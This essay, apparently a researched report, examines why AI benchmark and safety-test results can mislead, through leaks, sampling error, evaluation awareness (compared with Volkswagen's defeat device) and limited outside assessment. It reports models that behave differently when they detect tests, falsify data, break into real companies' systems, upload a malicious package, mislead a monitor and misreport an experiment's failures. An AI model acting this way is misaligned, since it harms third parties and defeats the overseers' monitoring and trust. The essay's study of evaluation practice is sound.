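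New votes don't solve the rest of the problem, because a variant can win by suiting the Arena's voters, perhaps with longer and friendlier answers, without being better at anything else. New votes for an experimental version also reveal little about a different version that the company releases. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the Arena's early replies to the paper ignored withdrawn scores. If a company can hide its worse attempts, the public can't tell whether it usually builds good models or got one good result out of dozens.

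### Outside measurement in late 2026

Gaps as large as o3's seem to be unusual. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight leading models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with its own measurements. Seven of the published scores came from the developers. The largest difference was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 69.8 per cent according to Meta and 67 according to Epoch. None of the differences was statistically significant. But Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so the comparison would usually have missed an exaggeration of 3 or 4 points.

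Honest testers can also get different results because they set up the same model differently. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch study in which one model scored between 74 and 80 per cent on GPQA Diamond, depending on the settings. The software around the model can matter even more. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own software, which let it keep earlier reasoning, but 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's default software. The higher-scoring run also cost less, $19,000 against $26,000, according to Willison. Both scores are valid, but customers will learn more from the one whose set-up is closer to their own.

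*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors run all the benchmarks that developers report when they release a model. This would make the scores easier to compare, but the auditors would still have to agree on the settings.

The choice of tasks also affects the results. Epoch combines many benchmarks into an index of capabilities, on which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly level. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports how these two and four other models did on tasks from Epoch's own work. Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task.

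An earlier round in October used 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project. Each model received about as much background as a new employee and had one attempt without help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the work against a list of requirements. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that work that scores 65 per cent still fails, because an employee who submitted it would have to revise it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

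A 17-point gap measured on so few tasks is imprecise. Suppose the November round also had 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks. The average difference would then have a standard error of 30/√11, or about 9 points, so a 17-point gap would be just under two standard errors from zero.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), another outside test, used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, and found that GPT-6.2 Astra led overall despite doing badly at software engineering. The models' predecessors had a similar split. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reported that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's overall index but three points behind it on software. The overall index would therefore have misled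 a buyer who wanted a model to write software.

### How many cases a re-test needs

Suppose a vendor claims that its hiring tool classifies 95 per cent of applications correctly, and a laboratory finds 90 per cent on 400 fresh ones. If the claim were true, the standard error would be

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 400) = 0.0109,

or about 1.1 percentage points. The laboratory's result is 5/1.09, or about 4.6, standard errors below the claim, which would happen by chance far less than once in a thousand tests. With only 50 applications, the same shortfall would be 1.6 standard errors and would prove little.

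The vendor's own 95 per cent was also an estimate. If the vendor had also tested 400 applications, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 points, and the gap would be 2.7 standard errors. Chance would then be a much more likely explanation than before, though still an unlikely one.

A tool can pass every trial in a test and still fail sometimes. If it fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After 300 applications without a mistake, the laboratory can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. An employer with 100,000 applicants could still see up to about 1,000 mistakes.

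Ruling out rare failures therefore takes many trials. To show with the same confidence that a tool fails less than once in 10,000 cases, the laboratory would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the tool failed even once, the laboratory would need more.

An auditor can use the same formula to decide how many of a company's records to check.

| Share of records that are false | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
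|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers are the same for a company with a hundred thousand records as for one with ten million. A company with few records needs slightly fewer checks. If it has 200 records and 10 are false, 51 checks are enough.

The figures in the table hold only if the auditor recognises every false record it checks. If it recognises only half of them, it needs 119 checks instead of 59 when 5 per cent of records are false. The auditor also has to choose the records at random, because a company that chose the 59 could leave out the false ones. If the auditor finds one false record among 59, the true share could be anywhere from well under 1 per cent to about 9 per cent.

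### Leaked questions and held-out tests

A large sample does not help if the model has already seen the answers. Developers train language models on vast amounts of internet text, which can include benchmark questions. According to *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* in Issues in Science and Technology, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed that several standard benchmarks had accidentally ended up in the training data.

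If a model can solve 60 per cent of a test's questions without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to a random 30 per cent, it will score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60, or 72 per cent, whether the developer or an outsider runs the questions. Epoch's check of the GPQA scores used the same questions as the developers, so it could not have detected a leak.

Training on similar questions can raise scores too. Singh and colleagues trained a model with different shares of Chatbot Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions that resemble those in the Arena. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena objects that an AI judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much with the Arena's human voters.

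Testing a model on new questions can reveal whether its score depends on having seen the old ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on new test items from June to August 2026 because the model might have seen older ones in training. But scores are hard to compare if the new questions are easier or harder than the old ones. Epoch's researchers ran into this problem when they tested models on Slay the Spire, a nearly decade-old strategy game that models know a lot about, and on its 2026 sequel. GPT-6 Astra won 17 per cent of its games at the original's hardest setting and 35 per cent at the sequel's. Mantell and Stewart reasonably conclude that the models' success didn't come only from prior knowledge, but the comparison can't show how much that knowledge helped, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier.

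A better method is to write all the questions together and keep a random selection secret. If a model does much better on the published questions than on the secret ones, a leak is the likely reason. The method depends on who holds the secret questions.

FrontierMath shows how complicated custody of a benchmark's problems and solutions can get. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement, and Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions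 before it announced o3, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. The o3 scores don't show whether OpenAI kept that agreement.

Comparing a model's score on the 50 held-out problems with its score on the other 250 could reveal only a large leak. For a model that solves about 25 per cent of the problems, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about 6.7 points, so a leak that added less than about 13 points would usually go unnoticed. OpenAI could also have solved the 50 problems or trained on similar ones, although solving them would have taken expert mathematicians a lot of time.

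Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to share the 300 problems with anyone else, so another laboratory could not freely repeat Epoch's measurement. Ideally, someone other than the developer would own the held-out questions and let a second laboratory use them. Running the test on the developer's computers also exposes the questions, unless it runs in an enclave like the one in Google DeepMind's pilot.

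### Should certification require a random sample?

A benchmark is a fixed list of questions, and even a perfect score doesn't show how often a product will fail in use. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) argues that regulators should not certify an AI system without a test designed to measure this failure rate. The paper criticises a draft of the EU AI Act. Like the draft, the final Act sets no minimum accuracy.

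The provider would have to define the population of cases in which people will use the system, precisely enough that an outsider could draw cases from it at random. A minimum level of performance would then be set, based on an analysis of what could go wrong. After training is complete, a tester would draw fresh cases at random and calculate how confident anyone can be that the system meets the minimum.

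For a hiring tool, the population might be all applications for warehouse jobs that Austrian employers receive next year through a particular website. A tester could draw 400 of them at random as they arrive. Nessler and colleagues consider a test set meaningless if it is merely described as "representative", because nobody can calculate how far its results may be from the truth. They also reject fixed test sets for certification, because nobody could rule out that the developers had learned something about the questions.

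Their statistical argument is correct, and applying it would have exposed several weaknesses in the emotion recognition trial, where researchers had few photographs of people over 70 and tested no real visitors. Doms works for TÜV Austria, a certification company that could sell such tests, but this doesn't affect the mathematics.

A more serious objection is that testing can be expensive. Nessler and colleagues accept that many applications will need a large number of cases, though testers can use them more efficiently by sampling important groups more heavily. If 5 per cent of applicants are over 60, a random sample of 400 will contain about 20 of them. If the system's true accuracy for this group is 80 per cent, the standard error of the measured accuracy will be about 9 percentage points. Sampling 200 applicants over 60 and 200 younger ones instead reduces it to less than 3 points. To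 get the overall accuracy, the tester weights the older group's result by 5 per cent and the younger group's by 95 per cent.

The population is also hard to define for a general-purpose model, which people may use for anything from recipes to legal advice. A certifier could instead require a separate test for each high-risk use, which would fit the EU AI Act's list of such uses but leave out unforeseen ones. Even for a single use, the population can change. A tool that does well on this year's applications may do worse next year, when more applicants use AI to write them. Attackers won't choose cases at random either, so a low average failure rate is little protection against someone looking for failures.

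An article in Issues in Science and Technology argues that fixed minimums have a deeper problem because developers will optimise for whatever a regulator measures, sometimes at the expense of what it doesn't. Testing on fresh random cases prevents a tool from memorising the answers, but not this kind of optimisation. The article recommends using several measures that constrain each other, and letting every major evaluation framework expire unless someone shows that it still works. These proposals are compatible with random sampling, which makes each measurement more reliable but doesn't determine what to measure.

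### When the benchmark measures something else

An outsider who reruns a benchmark will also repeat any errors in it. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12 after finding errors in 42 per cent of the total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Two laboratories using the old version could have reported closely matching scores that were both wrong.

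Even an error-free benchmark may not measure the property claimed. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, and people may prefer a confident answer that is false. Mathematics benchmarks measure how well a model solves problems with a definite answer, which is a small part of most jobs. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88 per cent on the hardest group of problems when Epoch tested it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that human judges rated the same model's work at least as good as a paid professional's on only 15.8 per cent of a set of real freelance projects. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 88 per cent to a customer who needs an architectural drawing, although the mathematics benchmark does not test that skill.

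A re-test also shows only how the model behaved during the test, and some models can recognise when someone is testing them.

Examining the benchmark itself can reveal some of these problems, and Epoch began doing this publicly in October 2026. In the eight reviews it announced on 23 October, Epoch rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed. The available information was not enough to reach a verdict on the other four.

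## Tests that the tested system can recognise: diesel cars and language models

Repeating a test under the same conditions can't expose a system that changes its behaviour under those conditions. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the limit on nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but exceeded it many times over on the road. Many language models can also tell a test from ordinary use, and testers disagree about how much this distorts the results.

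### Clean in the laboratory

American carmakers largely certify their own cars. The manufacturer runs a car on rollers through a published cycle of speeds and stops, measures the exhaust and reports the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which repeats some of the tests. A published cycle makes results comparable across cars and lets the regulator repeat a test exactly, but the manufacturer also knows in advance how the car will be driven during the test.

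Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned the study. The researchers drove five routes in California: a highway into Los Angeles, city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road. Two of the cars also went through the standard test cycle at the certification laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator. The emissions limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

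| Car | Laboratory cycle | Five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | No laboratory result reported | Within the limit, except about 10 times over on the mountain road |

Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. If anything, emissions should have been higher in the laboratory, because the laboratory cycle begins with a cold engine, which usually pollutes more, and the road tests used warm engines. None of the cars had a fault code.

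The researchers also drove car B nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit, but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour. A tester who had chosen only a flat highway might have passed the car.

The laboratory readings were accurate. An honest independent tester who repeated the test cycle would have got similar readings, and a tamper-proof chip could have signed every figure. It was a mistake to infer from these readings how the cars would behave on the road.

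### From a discrepancy to a guilty plea

Thompson and colleagues didn't accuse anyone. They left the makers' names out of their summary and limited their conclusions to the three cars. This was sensible, because emissions can differ between laboratory and road for innocent reasons, since any fixed test cycle leaves out some driving conditions, such as steep hills. The university later confirmed in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) that the two cars with high emissions were Volkswagens.

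According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the EPA and CARB demanded an explanation for the discrepancy. In September 2015, 16 months after the study, Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. Such software is known as a defeat device and is illegal. About 590,000 vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 had it, and some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of pollution.

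In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. Together, these came to about $7,300 per car, on top of an earlier multi-billion-dollar settlement. The risk of such penalties had not deterred the company, perhaps because detection seemed unlikely while official tests used cycles that the software could recognise. A week after the EPA sent Volkswagen its first notice, it told all manufacturers that it would add checks for defeat devices to its own tests, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reported.

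### How well models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham and colleagues were the first to measure it systematically, in 2025. They gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which.

The score in such studies is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall, and scores reached 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work. The people Needham and colleagues tested did better than the models, scoring 0.92 overall.

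Li and colleagues tested 12 newer models on 746 transcripts. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether the user wanted to get a practical task done or to measure the model. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

The rise from 0.83 to 0.89 is a poor measure of progress, because Li and colleagues changed both the transcripts and the questions, and their own results show that such choices matter. Every model they used as a judge rated conversations with one Claude model as more lifelike than those with other models, and choosing questions to suit one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08.

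A model may also detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found in each a signal that helped separate test prompts from real ones. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at recognising tests.

All these studies measure an ability that a model may have but not use. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

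Even imperfect recognition could distort a result. Suppose a model correctly recognises 80 per cent of tests but also mistakes 20 per cent of real tasks for tests, which would fit a score of about 0.88. Suppose it breaks a rule in 10 per cent of the tasks it takes for real and never in those it takes for tests. Testers would see it break the rule in 2 per cent of tasks (0.2 × 10) and users in 8 per cent (0.8 × 10), so the test would understate the problem by a factor of four. Volkswagen's software recognised the laboratory cycle so reliably that the test showed no problem.

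### What developers and outside testers reported

Developers have begun to discount some of their own results for this reason. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the model could commit blackmail or attempt murder in a fictional setting. Anthropic explained that the model often wrote that it was being tested, so the company did not trust the results to represent real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). In June 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's awareness of being evaluated as significant and not always verbalised.

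OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, gives the fullest account of a language model recognising possible tests. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version for deception and sabotage. At a high reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. Astra's share was 50.6 per cent at the maximum setting.

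Astra behaved well in most of Apollo's tests. In one simulated research task it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had so little time.

Two other tests of Astra gave very different results. OpenAI set the model extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a tempting shortcut outside the permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulation in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

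*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's exercise was contrived and easy to recognise as a test. Astra's reasoning did often mention how OpenAI would grade it. OpenAI says in the card that this reasoning was largely about whether the task was deliberately impossible. It also concedes that finding no attacks on two planted targets is limited evidence about other tasks. The critic may be wrong about why Astra did not take the shortcut, but the 60 attacks AISI found show that OpenAI's result of zero attacks did not hold in a different exercise.

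### Where the comparison with Volkswagen fails

Volkswagen programmed its cars to deceive the regulator. A language model may learn during training to behave differently in tests than in real use, without anyone intending it. Developers train models largely on artificial tasks, many of them in simulated offices or websites, and reward the behaviour they want there. Anthropic suspects that this can incline a model to conclude that it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure. An honest developer could therefore unknowingly sell a model whose test results are misleading.

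The remedy also differs between the two cases. Investigators could look for Volkswagen's second set of engine settings, and the company could admit to having written it. But a language model has no separate block of code for tests that an inspector could read, and its developer may have nothing to admit. It would also be harder to establish intent in law.

A model that recognises a test can behave either better or worse in it. The cars were always cleaner in the test, but a model that takes its surroundings for a simulation may be more reckless than usual, because no one can get hurt in a simulation. A bad result can therefore be as misleading as a good one.

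### Testing that looks for failures

Adversarial testing looks for failures under conditions the developer did not choose. The developer's lack of control is the most important feature, and the road study had it because Volkswagen's engineers had no say in the routes. To test a hiring tool this way, an employer could let a tester submit invented applications through its ordinary website over several months, mixed in with real ones. The vendor would know that tests might happen, but not when they would happen or which applications were invented.

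The tasks also have to be realistic enough that a system has little reason to treat them differently from real work. OpenAI tried to achieve this by starting from 54,218 real coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. Astra produced the next step in each task, while another model simulated the computer's response. OpenAI counted 34 serious violations by Astra, such as using a password without permission, compared with 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

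The imitation was good but imperfect. Another model, asked to pick the genuine step from a pair, chose Astra's step 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the two were indistinguishable. Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, against 0.76 per cent in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. OpenAI's staff also use the model differently from the company's customers.

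Testers should gain from finding failures, for example through a bonus for each confirmed failure. The bonus would have to depend on the failure's severity, as judged by someone other than the tester, or testers would submit hundreds of trivial failures.

No test can replace evidence from real use, such as complaints, accident reports and samples of ordinary activity. Real use is the only setting in which a system is correct to classify its situation as real. However, this evidence arrives late, and for some products, such as hiring tools, there is hardly any.

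AISI's result refutes any claim that Astra always keeps to the intended targets in a simulated exercise, because one confirmed failure is enough to do so. It doesn't show that Astra would attack outsiders in 12 per cent of real cases, since AISI designed the exercise to provoke such attacks. Astra's reasoning also often included the possibility that the exercise was simulated, sometimes after correctly spotting mistakes in the simulation. AISI regards its result as notably weaker evidence about the real world if Astra attacks only when it has correctly identified a simulation, and was running further experiments to find out whether this is the case.

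A search that finds nothing proves much less, because the tester may have looked in the wrong place or the system may have recognised the test. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has a serious fault, and a tester would find it half the time. If the tester finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) = 0.18, or 18 per cent.

If the model recognises half of the tests that would have exposed the fault, the tester's chance of finding it falls to 24 per cent.

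### A simulation that was connected to the internet

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

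Each model's task was to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company, and it broke into the real company in four runs. Each time, it acknowledged in its reasoning that the system was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated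 company's application but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Nobody had checked Anthropic's description of the test. A report that the models had run "in a simulation without internet access" would have been properly written and honestly signed, but false. Somebody could have checked the claim by trying to reach an outside website from the test machines. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand could have prevented the incidents.

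Isolation would not have made the models' behaviour acceptable. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, largely because the models' reasoning kept referring to a simulation. In September, after a longer inquiry and the discovery of a fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

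The best evidence comes from an experiment on Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of information from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in its reasoning for only about 1 per cent. Anthropic conceded that it should not have relied on the model's own account to make such strong claims about what the model believed.

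That account also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 per cent when it could see only the inputs and actions.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent, but only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the figures imply for real systems. With the release of Mythos 5.1, it reported that it had also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

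### Cost, skill and the size of the effect

Adversarial testing can be expensive. The road study was cheap, but it needed only three cars and public roads. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award at about $69,000, after a proposal for $194,000 with several optional parts. A convincing imitation of a company's computer systems takes far more work to build, and each run in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. A small vendor of hiring tools may be able to afford only a few hundred disguised applications.

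Results also depend on the testers' skill. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A less capable team might have found nothing and honestly reported that the safeguards held. AISI could not verify OpenAI's final repair, so customers still had to rely on the developer's word. Luck also matters. In slides about the road study, West Virginia University (2019) acknowledges that "serendipity played a major role".

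The most difficult objection is that evaluation awareness may not change results much. When OpenAI removed every coding task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious violations than its predecessor. This is useful evidence that Astra is an improvement, but weaker evidence that the measured rates are right, because the filter catches only awareness that a model states in its reasoning.

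A better experiment changes only how real the surroundings look. Anthropic did this on a small scale by replaying the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan for the malicious package. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model's reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. When Anthropic instead inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model abandoned that route in every replay, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated route.

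## Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic could replay Mythos 5's decision about the malicious package because it had the model, the transcripts and the model's written reasoning. Outside testers have usually had only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Developers also use models internally before release. The danger from that use depends partly on how well the company monitors the models, which a test of the model alone can't measure.

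In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. In October, METR published a review of one of Anthropic's most important safety claims, but its reviewers did not have this inside access.

### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models as "low". A misaligned model pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developer did not intend. The report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that only Anthropic staff used.

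The argument has eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that an undetected severe fault running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic also considered its safeguards "likely" to prevent or limit a catastrophe if a model was misaligned only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the fault was pervasive.

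Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking a hidden, pervasive fault very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, a review of how it had trained these models, and tests of the models themselves. Two of these, taken alone, supported only a judgement of "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can make a strong case together, but only if they don't share a weakness. Anthropic acknowledges one possible shared weakness, which is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

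### What METR could check

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, but did not change its conclusions.

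The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers could therefore check whether the public report gave a fair impression of the internal one, and whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence.

The assessors had to trust Anthropic about the evidence itself. As with a governance record, a reader can't tell from the report whether the tests ran as described, whether the examples were typical or whether Anthropic had left out an awkward result. METR had more information for its first review of this kind, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which also drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff.

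The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

### Agreeing with a claim without verifying it

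Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing one, is misaligned and gets past the safeguards. The risk is then the product of three probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold. With invented figures, a developer and an assessor might see it like this:

| | Capable | Misaligned | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, today's model | 1% | 10% | 20% | 0.02% |
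| Assessor, today's model | 1% | 50% | 80% | 0.4% |
| Developer, a stronger model | 80% | 10% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Assessor, a stronger model | 80% | 50% | 80% | 32% |

Both might call today's risk low while disagreeing about alignment and safeguards. That disagreement hardly matters while the model is too weak to do much harm, but it becomes very important once the model is stronger. A reader who sees only that METR "agreed" might wrongly assume that it also endorsed the safeguards.

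An assessor's agreement that the risk is low is also weak evidence if the assessor would probably have agreed even if the risk were high. Suppose reviewers conclude that the risk is low 90 per cent of the time when it is low and 60 per cent of the time when it is high. A reader who was 80 per cent sure that the risk was low should be only 86 per cent sure after a favourable review.

METR's review was still useful because it showed the public which part of the argument to rely on and which to doubt. It also limits the conclusion to the period before a substantially more capable model arrives.

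METR has tested some safeguards more directly, by trying to get past them instead of relying on the developer's account of how well they work. In an exercise published in March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of publications. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, also found some vulnerabilities.

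### METR's staff inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six members received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. It can, however, require redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, who include SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

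METR had already been working at Anthropic since August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

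The access revealed a difference between what Anthropic published and what it believed. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's public report stated that the speed-up from AI had "not yet" reached a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement may have been literally true, but it sounded much more certain than the private one, and only someone with both versions could see the difference.

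METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also disagrees with Anthropic on substance. It accepts that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical of Anthropic's February report. It found that the section on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion, then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the report.

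Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative in its newer report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so the public can't examine it. Anthropic said its aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole text of the lightweight review, for which METR had less access and weaker evidence, but removed nothing.

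Preparing records for an outside assessor can uncover problems before the assessor reads them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that while the company was gathering transcripts for METR in August, it noticed a set that its first search for break-ins had missed. A scan of that set revealed the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

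### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI announced a narrower arrangement on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays before publication.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limit on publication |
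|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
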